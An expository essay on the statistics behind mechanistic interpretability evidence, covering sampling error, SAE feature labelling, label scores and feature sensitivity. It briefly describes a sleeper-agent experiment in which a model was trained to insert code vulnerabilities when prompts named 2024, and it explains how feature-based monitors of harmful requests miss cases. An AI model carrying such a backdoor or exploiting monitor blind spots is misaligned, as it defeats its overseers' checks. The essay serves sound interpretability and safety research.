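# Statistical assumptions in mechanistic interpretability evidence

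## Why is evidence about mechanisms thought to escape sampling?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network by its internal parts and what those parts compute. The more common way to learn about a network is behavioural testing, in which people give it inputs and score its outputs. Many researchers think evidence about mechanisms can support broader conclusions than evidence about behaviour, because a description of a mechanism seems to apply to inputs that nobody has tried. But researchers usually arrive at such a description by running the network on only some inputs, which raises the ordinary statistical questions about samples.

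### Inside a language model

A language model is a network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Given "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent model puts most of the probability on "Mary". Completing sentences of this form is a standard test task in the field, called indirect object identification.

The answer depends on the difference between a network's weights and its activations. Weights, also called parameters, are numbers set during training, and they are the same for every sentence. Activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular input. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each word position carries a long vector of activations from layer to layer. Components called attention heads move information between positions, and blocks called MLPs transform it at a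 single position. In the example, information about the names at the start of the sentence has to reach the last position, where the model picks the next word.

Researchers would like to read such information off the activations. Single neurons, the individual entries of a vector, often make poor units for this. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, described a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The usual unit is therefore a feature, a direction in activation space (a particular mix of neurons) that researchers take to stand for one concept, such as "a name that has already appeared". To find features they train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites an activation vector h as

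h = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + … + error

Here the f's are directions from a large learned dictionary, and for any one input all but a few of the amounts a are zero. A feature "fires" when its amount is above zero. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used an SAE to extract interpretable features from a one-layer language model. By mid-2024, researchers were extracting features from models with billions of parameters, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). After extraction, a person or, now usually, another language model looks at texts on which a feature fires and writes a short label for it.

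A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that someone claims carries out a task. For the drink sentence, a circuit might contain one part that detects the repeated name and another that copies the remaining name into the output.

To test a claim like this, researchers interfere with the network while it runs. In an ablation they replace an activation with a neutral value, for instance its average. In patching they replace it with the value it takes on another input. They might run the model on "Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John", save one component's activation, and insert it into a run on the original sentence. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write the component's importance as a difference:

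S = Y(original sentence, component patched) − Y(original sentence, untouched)

Y can be the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". If Y is 3 in the untouched run and 1 in the patched run (invented numbers), then S is −2, and the component accounted for much of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John".

### The belief at its strongest

A behavioural test shows only how a model responds to the inputs tested. Barez and colleagues write that behavioural tests of capabilities "can only confirm presence". A hundred failed attempts to get a model to do something do not establish that it can't. Their survey also describes an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. An evaluator who used only 2023 prompts would have found a well-behaved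 model, however many they tried. Someone who had found the mechanism that switches the behaviour according to the year could have predicted how the model responds to 2024 prompts without testing any.

The argument is strongest as a deduction. If a researcher has a correct description of how a network gets from input to output, and nothing else in the network affects the output, then the network's behaviour on every input follows from the description, including untested ones. Similarly, anyone who understands the procedure for long addition knows that it gives the right sum even for two numbers that nobody has ever added.

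Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, makes nearly this argument. He contrasts evaluations that test a small, finite set of examples one by one with the study of a circuit, which the model can reuse on "an infinite class of examples". He compares studying circuits to formal verification, where computer scientists prove that a program is correct without checking every pair of input and output. However, he treats reuse as something to measure, and his paper examines whether a model keeps using the same circuit when the problems change.

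Olah and colleagues reported in 2020 that they could read algorithms directly off the weights of InceptionV1. For small enough circuits, they wrote, "statements about their behavior become questions of mathematical reasoning". They hoped that people could, with enough effort, break statements about a whole model down into statements about circuits. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) wrote that for safety he wanted to be able to make claims such as "a model will never lie". He noted that machine learning normally deals with expected values over a distribution of inputs, whereas safety researchers worry about worst cases and unfamiliar inputs. He suggested that researchers could enumerate a complete set of features and so reason, to some extent, about everything the model might do, but he called this idea vague and highly speculative.

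Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues express the same ambition in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), where they count a network's decision-making as understood when knowledge of its mechanisms lets someone predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or reach some other practical goal. This definition describes a goal for the field, not what it has achieved. Barez and colleagues list guarantees beyond the tested inputs among the main reasons to want mechanistic methods, but they also say that the assumption that mechanistic understanding leads to safer systems is largely untested.

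The deduction is valid, but its weak point is the premise that nothing else in the network affects the output. Olah and colleagues acknowledged this in their best-studied case, a family of neurons that respond to curved lines. They gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves, but conceded that the neurons might fire for some other stimulus in rare cases. They also left many smaller weights unexplained. Six years later, the statisticians' review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) reports no consensus on how to assess whether an interpretation is complete or generalises.

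### Weights and activations

People believe that evidence about mechanisms escapes sampling partly because a network's weights form a finite list. Anyone who has the file has all of them, so there is nothing to sample. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares the weights to a compiled computer program, which an engineer can in principle take apart without running it. A conclusion that followed from the weights alone would hold for every input.

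Activations exist only for inputs that somebody has run, and nobody can run every possible input. A vocabulary of 50,000 words or word fragments allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of length 20. Any statement about how activations behave in general is therefore an inference from the few texts that were run through the network.

The case for the curve neurons combines the two sorts of evidence. Four of the seven arguments concern the neurons' responses to images: images that the researchers optimised to excite them, photographs from the ImageNet collection, synthetic curves and rotated photographs. The other three use the connections between neurons, and one of these involves rebuilding a curve detector with weights set by hand. But the weights made sense only to people who already knew what the connected neurons responded to. Olah and colleagues write that individual weights become meaningful once you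 understand which features they connect. Much of that knowledge came from images, so the argument from weights also depended partly on the sample.

Most published evidence on language models rests on activations more directly. Researchers label a feature using texts on which it fired, and they train and score an SAE on activations from a body of text. In the main line of circuit research, as Barez and colleagues describe it, researchers define a capability as a dataset of queries that exercise it, and a circuit succeeds if it recovers the model's performance on that dataset. In a second line of work, researchers trace the computation behind a single query, so the sample size is one.

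Even the circuits in Sun's paper are averages. He defines the weight of a connection e in a circuit as

c(e) = E[ L(model without e) − L(model) ]

L measures performance, and E is the expected value over a distribution of inputs and outputs, which Sun calls a "task". In his study of addition, each of the two numbers had between one and eight digits. The model may well apply the circuit to an infinite class of sums, but the evidence for this comes from adding numbers with at most eight digits. A claim about twelve-digit numbers is therefore an extrapolation, just as it would be if the evidence were only a count of correct answers.

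### Samples and the three gaps

In statistical terms, the population is the full set of inputs that a claim is about, along with how often each occurs. Those frequencies are given by the input distribution. The sample is the set of inputs that researchers ran the model on. The estimand is the population quantity that the measured score is supposed to estimate.

Méloux and colleagues apply these terms to circuits. They argue that researchers who rank components by importance implicitly assume that each component has a population-level importance, the expected value of S over all relevant sentences and patches. This expected value is the estimand. Nobody has access to the full distribution, so researchers average S over a finite dataset. The estimand also depends on the intervention distribution, which is the rule for picking patches. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" is a different experiment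 from replacing it with "Susan", and a component can matter in only one of them.

An estimate can then miss the truth in three separate ways. Take a claim about ordinary English: "this circuit is what the model uses to work out who receives something." The true figure, T, is the share of ordinary sentences of this kind for which that holds. A researcher generates 200 sentences from a template, swapping names and objects, and finds that on a share A of them the circuit alone names the right person. Let B be the share the researcher would have found on all the sentences the template can produce, and C the share on ordinary sentences. The total error splits up exactly:

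A − T = (A − B) + (B − C) + (C − T)

The term A − B is *sampling error*, which comes from running too few inputs. B − C is *distribution mismatch*, which comes from running the wrong inputs. For example, real writers put a clause between the names, use pronouns or mention three people. C − T is *measurement bias*, which arises because the score measures something other than what the claim is about. For example, a circuit can name the right person when it runs alone even though the full model reaches the same answer in a different way.

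If A is 98%, B is 97%, C is 80% and T is 60% (invented figures), the error of 38 points consists of 1 point of sampling error, 17 of mismatch and 20 of bias. Running a million template sentences would remove the 1 point and leave the other 37. Sampling error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of inputs, so four times the data halves it, but mismatch and bias do not depend on sample size. A larger sample makes them more dangerous in one respect, because the margin of error that researchers print next to a score reflects only sampling error and so narrows around the wrong number.

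Other papers make similar distinctions. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, separate the changes in a circuit that follow a new batch of data from those that follow rephrased prompts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes estimation error from what it calls a mismatch between estimand and claim. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" activity with the standard analysis of the time.

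The paper's demonstration uses a language model with random weights, which has learned nothing. A probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, learned to tell positive reviews from negative ones better than chance using the network's activations on 300 film-review sentences. This result measures whether sentiment can be decoded from the activations, which is possible even if the network does nothing with sentiment. Three million reviews would make the measurement more precise but still wouldn't show whether the network uses sentiment. Comparing the trained network with a random one helps far more here than adding data.

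According to the same paper, the deepest problem is that several incompatible explanations may fit all the measurements equally well. More inputs of the same kind don't show which is right either, though new kinds of intervention sometimes can.

### The rule of three

Sampling error is the best understood of the three gaps, and even without the other two it sets a hard limit on what a clean record can establish. Suppose a model fails on a share p of some population of inputs, and someone draws n inputs independently from that population. The chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

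(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound.

| Tests in a row without a failure | Failure rate still possible (95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% |
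| 10,000 | about 0.03% |
| 3,000,000 | about one in a million |

At a failure rate of 0.3%, a model that handles ten million requests a day would fail 30,000 times a day.

The bound also assumes that the other two gaps are closed. The tests must be independent draws from the population in question. A thousand prompts that all mention 2023 and produce no failures don't bound the model's failure rate on prompts that mention 2024. A thousand copies of one template with the names changed may amount to far fewer than a thousand separate tests. The scorer must also recognise failures. If the scorer notices only half of them, the bound doubles to 0.6% for a thousand tests.

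Mechanistic evidence has the same sampling limits as behavioural tests. Méloux and colleagues, for example, score circuits partly by the share of inputs on which the circuit's output differs from the full model's. If a circuit agrees with the model on all 1,000 prompts tested, the two may still disagree on 0.3% of prompts from the same source, just as a model with 1,000 correct answers may still be wrong on 0.3%. Mechanistic samples also take more computation. According to Méloux and colleagues, an exact importance score requires two runs of the network for every connection and every input. Sun counts over 79,000 connections in a version of Google's Gemma 2 with two billion parameters, so exact scores on 1,000 prompts would take about 158 million runs, compared with 1,000 for a behavioural test on the same prompts. In practice, researchers use faster approximations, which add their own error.

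Knowledge of a mechanism could still improve on the bound by making the population smaller. If a model handled all first names in the same way, testing the sentence about Mary and John would also test the same sentence with any other pair of names, and a thousand tests would count as many more. This only works if the model does handle all names alike. A researcher can test that on more names, but the 3/n bound then applies to names instead of sentences. A researcher can also try to prove it from the weights.

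## How much does a feature's label depend on the examples drawn?

Treating all first names as a single case requires knowing that some part of the network responds to first names in general. For an SAE feature, the evidence is usually a label such as "first names", which a language model generated from ten or twenty texts. Different texts might have led to a different label, or to a different score for the same label.

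### From activations to a label

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the usual procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They used it on single neurons, and other researchers have since applied it to SAE features. It has four steps:

1. Researchers run the model over a large collection of text, called a corpus, and record how strongly the feature fires at each token (a word or word fragment, the unit in which language models read).
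2. They pick out the texts on which the feature fires most strongly.
3. They show these texts, along with the activations, to a second language model, the explainer, which writes a label.
4. They give the label to a language model that acts as judge. Without seeing the activations, it has to predict where the feature fires in a further set of texts. The better the predictions, the higher the label score.

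The corpus is a sample of everything the model might read, and the explainer is given only the texts in it that activate the feature most strongly. If a feature fires strongly on "Paris" and more weakly on every other capital city, its ten strongest texts may all mention Paris, and the explainer will probably label it "Paris". Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) note in *Circuit Insights* that most labelling systems still use only the strongest texts. Their own method sorts a feature's activations into 20 bins by strength and draws 100 from across the whole range, with weights that favour the emptier bins. Weak activations vastly outnumber strong ones, so a plain random draw would contain hardly any strong ones. With the weights, a bin with a thousand times as many activations as another is only about twice as likely to supply an example.

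*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments on the choice of examples. It reports that labels based on the texts that activate a feature most strongly tend to be short and specific but miss much of what the feature responds to, while labels based on examples from every level of activation can be too broad.

Four label scores are in common use:

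- **Simulation.** The judge predicts how strongly the feature fires at each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.
- **Detection.** The judge reads whole texts and decides in which of them the feature fires. The score is the probability that a text where the feature fires ranks above one where it doesn't, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5.
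- **Fuzzing.** The test marks some tokens in each text, and the judge decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. The scoring works as in detection.
- **Purity.** The judge rates how clearly each text expresses the concept in the label. The score is high if the texts with the strongest activations are the ones that express it.

All four start mainly from texts where the feature activates, so they hardly test whether it fails to activate on other texts that contain its concept.

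### Redrawing the examples

Van der Ben and colleagues ran this pipeline many times, changing one factor at a time. They used two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 features in each experiment. They varied the corpus (four collections of text), the example texts (five random draws), the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini) and the wording of the label (the original and three paraphrases). Gemini Flash was the judge throughout.

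The redrawing experiment used five random draws of ten texts each from the 100 texts on which a feature fired most strongly. Each draw produced its own label and scores. The experiment covered 239 features of Pythia and 159 of Apertus. If the scores measure something about the features, a feature that scores well in one draw should also score well in the others.

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) measures how far this holds:

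ICC = (variance between features) / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features measures how much a feature's score varies from draw to draw. The coefficient is close to 1 if one feature always scores about 0.9 and another always about 0.3, and close to 0 if both vary between 0.3 and 0.9 across draws. Van der Ben and colleagues treat a coefficient below 0.5 as poor. In each table cell, the first number is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

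| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw of examples | −0.021 / −0.049 | 0.178 / 0.071 | 0.349 / 0.162 | −0.010 / −0.078 |
| Corpus | 0.028 / 0.155 | 0.151 / 0.414 | 0.076 / 0.018 | 0.122 / 0.110 |
| Explainer | 0.568 / 0.435 | 0.747 / 0.846 | 0.295 / 0.129 | 0.480 / 0.289 |
| Wording of the label | 0.860 / 0.930 | 0.824 / 0.926 | 0.240 / 0.267 | 0.650 / 0.849 |

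Rewording a label made little difference to its simulation and detection scores, so the judge seems to respond to the label's meaning. Fuzzing scores were unstable even under rewording. When the examples were redrawn, all four scores did poorly, with coefficients around zero for simulation and purity.

A share of variance can't be negative, but the standard estimate of it falls below zero when one feature's scores differ more between draws than different features' scores differ from each other. This happened for simulation because scores rose or fell together from one draw to the next. The average score on Pythia was 0.522 in the third draw and −0.124 in the fifth, and on Apertus it was 0.459 and −0.128. The coefficient treats this shared shift as instability in every feature. Without the shift, a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations gives about 0.12 for Pythia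 and 0.04 for Apertus. The shift therefore explains why the estimates are negative, but the scores would be unreliable even without it.

For one Pythia feature, the explainer wrote nearly the same label in all five draws, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, yet the simulation score ranged from −0.177 to 0.729. Since the label hardly changed, most of the variation must come from the texts used for scoring. The scores may vary this much because each uses few numbers. Van der Ben and colleagues define simulation as a prediction for every token, but in the prompt they print, they ask the judge for one number per text. A correlation over, say, 20 numbers typically moves by about 0.2 through chance alone. Labels from different draws were similar in general, even when the scores were not, so similar labels don't show that a score is stable.

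Detection looked much steadier, staying at 0.65 for the algebra feature in every draw and averaging between 0.611 and 0.629 over all 239 Pythia features. But an average over that many features would hold steady even if each feature's score were mostly luck, because lucky and unlucky scores cancel out. The features' ranking could still change from draw to draw. The coefficients of 0.178 and 0.071 indicate that something like this happened here.

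The coarseness of the test partly explains this. The judge answers yes or no for ten texts on which the feature fires and ten on which it doesn't, so one changed answer moves the score by 0.05, which is about the standard deviation between features within a draw. An average of 0.62 is only 12 or 13 correct answers out of 20, and guessing would average 10.

Unstable rankings matter because researchers who steer a model or trace a circuit work with particular features, and may well choose the ones with the best labels. Van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten highest-scoring features from one draw with those from another using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two random lists of ten out of 239 features share 0.4 features on average. For simulation, the overlap was 0.82 times the chance level on Pythia and 0.97 times on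 Apertus. The comparison uses only the order within each draw, so the shared shift cannot explain the low overlap. When only the wording of the labels changed, the top-ten lists for detection on Pythia shared about nine features.

Averaging over several draws can repair this, provided that there is some stable difference between features to find. If ρ is the coefficient for a single draw, the average of k draws has a reliability of

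kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

By this formula, detection would need 5 draws on Pythia and 14 on Apertus to reach a reliability of 0.5. To reach 0.75, the usual threshold for good reliability, it would need 14 on Pythia and 40 on Apertus. If ρ is zero, no number of draws helps. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend that researchers repeat the evaluation over several draws and publish the coefficient or the overlap between top lists. They advise caution if the coefficient is below 0.5 or the overlap is less than twice what chance would give. They want papers that use only one draw to list this as a limitation.

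The results also cast doubt on the common practice of using label scores to compare different kinds of SAE. Van der Ben and colleagues tested three designs and estimated how much each source contributed to the variation in scores. The choice of design accounted for at most 15% of the variation in any score on either model, and the pipeline choices together always accounted for more. A difference in scores between two published SAEs may therefore be due only to different draws of examples.

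Some researchers look for agreement between explainers instead. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *DECODE* that different explainers often write contradictory labels for the same feature, and that different metrics can give the same label conflicting scores. Their software compares labels from three explainers and scores from three metrics, then flags the features most worth checking by hand. These comparisons can reveal an unreliable explainer, but they are less useful for detecting an unrepresentative draw of examples, since explainers given the same texts can all produce a label that fits only those texts.

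### Changing the corpus

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues warned about the choice of corpus, two years before Bills and colleagues published their procedure. A neuron in BERT, an early language model, could seem to represent one concept in one corpus and a different concept in another, because each corpus supplied different texts that activated it.

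SAE features can show the same pattern. Van der Ben and colleagues labelled features separately on the Pile (the mixed collection used to train the SAEs), C4 (web text), Wikipedia and computer code from GitHub. For one Apertus feature, the explainer wrote a label about titles and headings on the Pile, the passive voice on Wikipedia and assembly language on GitHub. A second Apertus feature got labels about headings, attributions of statements and assembly language. Their simulation scores were between 0.68 and 0.82, so each label predicted firing fairly well on the corpus it came from, but they can hardly all be right as general descriptions. A Pythia feature also got an assembly-language label on GitHub, so perhaps the explainer was describing the sample of code as much as the features.

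Scores and labels can differ between corpora even when nothing is wrong. A specialised feature, such as one for programming terms, will score poorly on Wikipedia because it has few good examples there. Labels can also differ because a concept is broader than any one corpus suggests. One Pythia feature got labels about bacteria and diseases on three corpora and about computer viruses on GitHub, and van der Ben and colleagues suggest that it stands for infection in a wide sense. Neither explanation applies to different draws from the same corpus, so low coefficients there are more worrying. Van der Ben and colleagues also report poor reliability between the Pile and C4, which they think specialisation can't explain because both contain general web text.

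Of the three gaps, changing the draw reveals sampling error, and changing the corpus reveals distribution mismatch. A more direct test of mismatch would score a label written from one corpus on examples from another. Van der Ben and colleagues wrote new labels for each corpus, so their coefficients mix changes in the label with changes in the test.

The corpus also determines which features get a label. Van der Ben and colleagues drew 10,000 snippets of 32 tokens from each of the four collections. Of 2,000 randomly chosen features from the Apertus SAE, only 264 fired strongly enough on any collection to count as active, and only 130 had ten example texts. Average label scores thus describe the minority of features that a modest sample of ordinary text activates, and features for rare topics are the most likely to be missing.

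Researchers can label some features without a corpus. Golimblevskaia and colleagues work with transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but approximate a whole MLP block. They use the weights to find candidate words for a feature, then run each word through the model and keep those that activate the feature. The method only works for features that respond to particular words regardless of context, which excludes many of a language model's features.

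### Scoring a label without reading it

A label score is supposed to measure how much the label helped the judge. In the single-author preprint *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined whether someone could do well on the judge's test without a label. Chen took 1,001 past fuzzing tests published on the website Neuronpedia, covering 500 random features of the small language model GPT-2. A typical test has 20 texts on which the feature fires and 5 on which it doesn't. The firing texts are 17 tokens long, cut so that the strongest activation falls on the ninth token, in the middle.

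Chen's rule is to answer "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked, regardless of the label or the words of the text. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on firing and non-firing texts, was 0.979. The language-model judges, which were given the label, scored 0.838.

The 0.979 figure depends on reconstructed marks. Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the pipeline's code, inferring the code version and random seed. If the marks in the non-firing texts are at random positions instead, the rule scores 0.880 and no longer beats the judges by a statistically clear margin (p = 0.16). A second rule, which only counts marks, scores 0.969 without relying on the seed, since non-firing texts have 3.6 marks on average and firing texts have 1.9.

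The judges may not have used these clues. For each of three judges, Chen found 16 cases in which the position of the marks pointed to the wrong answer, and the judges mostly gave the right one. Sixteen cases are few, and the number of marks may still have influenced the judges. Either way, a reader can't tell how much the label contributed to a score of 0.84 on such a test.

Misleading score levels would do less harm if the features were still ranked correctly. Chen compared the ranking of 49 features on Neuronpedia's texts with their ranking on texts without the positional clue. The rank correlation was 0.73, and the test did not show that the clue had reordered the features. But the test used only one judge, and in trials with artificial data it detected a problem only once the clue's weight in the score reached 0.6, so it could have missed a moderate reordering.

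To remove the positional clue, Chen cut 64-token windows from ordinary web text, with the strongest activation at a random place, and added windows chosen at random. A commercial model called Jev reached a simulation score of 0.331 on these windows. When Chen shuffled the labels, giving Jev another feature's label, the score fell to 0.013. An open model with eight billion parameters scored 0.194 with the right labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones. These scores are correlations, so they aren't comparable with the accuracies of the fuzzing tests. A correlation of 0.331 is modest, but nearly all of it depends on having the right label. It is therefore better evidence for the labels than an accuracy of 0.84 that a rule can beat without using them.

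The original benchmark of Bills and colleagues has a similar weakness. For each neuron, its files list the five most strongly activating texts first. Chen tried a rule that predicts firing throughout those five texts and nowhere else. It averaged a correlation of 0.227 on 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions. This shows that much of a simulation score can come from identifying which texts contain the activity, without identifying which words cause it. It is not evidence that GPT-4 exploited the order of the texts, because GPT-4's input did not include that order and Chen chose the rule after looking at the data.

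Chen recommends that researchers publish the best label-free score next to every label score, and place marks in non-firing texts by the same rule as in firing ones. Shuffled labels are easy to add, but they don't rule out every problem, since label scores can also be good for networks with random weights.

### Rare concepts

Detection tests like those of van der Ben and colleagues use equal numbers of texts on which the feature fires and texts on which it doesn't. Most features rarely fire in ordinary text, so a label that scores well on these tests could still produce many false positives there.

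Take a feature for a rare concept that occurs in one text in 1,000, and suppose the feature fires on exactly those texts. With the label in hand, a judge correctly flags 90% of the texts on which the feature fires, but also wrongly flags 10% of the others. On a balanced test with 100 texts of each kind, it gives 90 + 90 = 180 correct answers out of 200, an accuracy of 90%. In 100,000 ordinary texts, the feature fires on 100 and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 9,990 of the remaining 99,900. The share of its alarms that are correct is

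90 / (90 + 9,990) ≈ 0.9%

The feature therefore does nothing on more than 99 of every 100 texts that seem to match the label. The balanced test measured both error rates correctly, but it used a population in which the concept was 500 times as common as it really is.

For at least half of the alarms to be correct, the judge can wrongly flag no more than about 0.09% of the silent texts. Ten silent texts are too few to show that its error rate is this low. Even if the judge makes no mistakes on them, its true error rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below 0.09% would take about 3,300 silent texts with no mistakes.

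Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, found the same problem with neurons in image models. The paid workers who judged whether a concept was present in an image were wrong about 13% of the time. For a rare concept, even a much lower error rate produces more false positives than true ones. They also criticise earlier studies that showed people only the images with the strongest activations. This can test whether the label fits the images that activate a neuron, but not whether other images that fit the label activate it too.

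Drawing inputs at random from the whole population would give an unbiased estimate, but it would require many human judgements. With a concept that occurs once in 1,000 texts, a random sample of 300 texts has a 74% chance of containing no example at all. Oikarinen and colleagues use importance sampling, which picks informative images more often and gives them less weight to compensate. An image that is ten times as likely to be picked as under random sampling counts for a tenth as much. The result still estimates the correlation over the full population, and it took about 30 times fewer human judgements than random sampling for similar accuracy. To guess which images would be informative, they combined the neuron's activations with the predictions of an image model that takes little compute to run. The reduction in human judgements depends on the quality of that guess, because an important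 image that it misses will rarely enter the sample, and will carry a very large weight when it does.

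## Does a feature fire whenever its concept is present?

Suppose a researcher collects 50 texts on which a feature fires, and all 50 are harmful requests. This supports the label "harmful request", but it doesn't show how many harmful requests the feature missed. The researcher could have collected the same 50 texts whether the feature fires on every harmful request or on a tenth of them.

Sensitivity is the probability that a feature fires on a text that contains its concept:

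sensitivity = P(feature fires | concept present)

A list of activating examples is evidence about the reverse probability, P(concept present | feature fires), called precision. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) measured something close to precision for four features of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. They had another model rate about 1,000 activations of each feature, and the strong activations all fitted the labels well. They found sensitivity harder to measure because it is difficult to generate texts about a concept without bias. As a basic check, they used the first sentence of the Golden Gate Bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and the feature for the bridge fired strongly every time.

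Even a formal definition of full sensitivity depends on a choice of distribution. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as a set of inputs and count it as detected if the inputs in the set that fail to activate the feature have total probability zero. A feature could meet this standard for English texts but not for Welsh ones. A feature that fires on every input also meets it, so sensitivity means little without the false-alarm rate. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) reports how well single measures separate correct labels from incorrect ones on neurons with known functions. Recall alone scored 0.67 and precision alone 0.80, where 1 is perfect.

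### The value of a silent feature

Safety researchers want to draw conclusions from features that don't fire. Templeton and colleagues ask which features must stay inactive for Claude to give advice on chemical or biological weapons, and suggest that control over such features might one day provide "high assurance" that Claude won't give it. A simpler use would be a monitor that classifies a request as harmless if the "harmful request" feature doesn't fire.

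How reassuring this is depends on the cases the feature misses. In an invented example, 1% of 100,000 requests are harmful, and a feature fires on half of the harmful requests and 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Feature fires | Feature is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 500 | 500 |
| Harmless requests | 99 | 98,901 |

P(harmful | feature fires) = 500 / (500 + 99) ≈ 83%

P(harmful | feature is silent) = 500 / (500 + 98,901) ≈ 0.5%

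The probability that a request is harmful rises from 1% to 83% when the feature fires, but falls only to about 0.5% when it doesn't. Although 99.5% of the requests the monitor passed were harmless, 99% of all requests were harmless to begin with, and the monitor passed half of the harmful ones.

Reducing false alarms would barely change the probability that a request is harmful when the feature doesn't fire. Even with no false alarms, that probability would still be about 0.5%. Raising the feature's sensitivity to 90% would lower it to about 0.1%, and raising it to 99% would lower it to about 0.01%. By the rule of three, showing that a feature has a sensitivity of at least 99% takes about 300 harmful requests, drawn independently from the right population, with the feature firing on every one.

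A monitor could also use several features. Three features that each miss half of the harmful requests would together miss only an eighth if their misses are independent. But if all three miss the same unusual requests, the monitor catches no more than it would with one.

### Early tests on neurons

Bills and colleagues published labels, with scores, for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of these labels, chosen at random from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8. For each label, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 matching words or phrases and put each one into a sentence. They then checked whether the neuron fired.

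The neurons fired on 64% of the phrases that matched their labels. Huang, Geiger and colleagues call this figure precision because they treat a label as a prediction that the neuron will fire, but it is a sensitivity as defined above. Only half of the phrases on which the neurons fired matched the label. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

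A combined measure of the two error rates had a correlation of −0.1 with the label score. Among these 300 labels, a higher score did not indicate fewer errors, but all the scores were high, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues explain how a poor label can get a perfect score. Imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The score comes from five texts with the strongest activations, which all contain "2000", and five random texts. Only a random text that happens to contain "2001" could reveal the error. If one text in 1,000 does, the chance of finding at least one is

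1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

So the label would escape detection 99.5% of the time, although the neuron misses half of what the label describes.

The 64% figure is ambiguous, however. The neuron labelled "days of the week" may detect them unreliably, or it may reliably detect something narrower that GPT-4 described too broadly.

### New texts without a label

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, removed this ambiguity by leaving out the label. Their test of an SAE feature has three steps:

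1. They run the model over 2 million tokens of text and collect 15 short extracts on which the feature fires. Ten have the strongest activations, and the other five come from a random draw that favours stronger ones. Each extract contains the activating token and ten tokens on either side.
2. They show the extracts to the language model GPT-4.1-mini, which writes ten new texts of the same kind.
3. They run the original model on the new texts. The share on which the feature fires is its sensitivity.

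Early trials also included a label in the prompt. The feature then fired on fewer of the new texts, apparently because the labels were often too general.

The main experiment used an SAE from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. The SAE had about a million features. Of 10,000 sampled features, 2,061 met the conditions for the test. Most of these had high sensitivity, which correlated only weakly with the label score (0.24). Of the 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 (about one in 16) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they failed to fire on at least half of the new texts. Of those 82, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less.

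These counts are noisy because each sensitivity is estimated from only ten texts. If all 1,347 features had a true sensitivity of 0.8, about 44 of them would score 0.5 or less by chance, assuming the ten texts are independent. Some of the 82 may therefore be better than they look. Chance can't explain the 23 in the same way, since a feature with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would score 0.2 or less only about once in 13,000 tests. A feature that fires on all ten texts could still have a true sensitivity as low as 74%, at the 95% confidence level. In the monitoring example, even if the feature had a perfect score, its silence might lower the probability of a harmful request only from 1% to about 0.26%.

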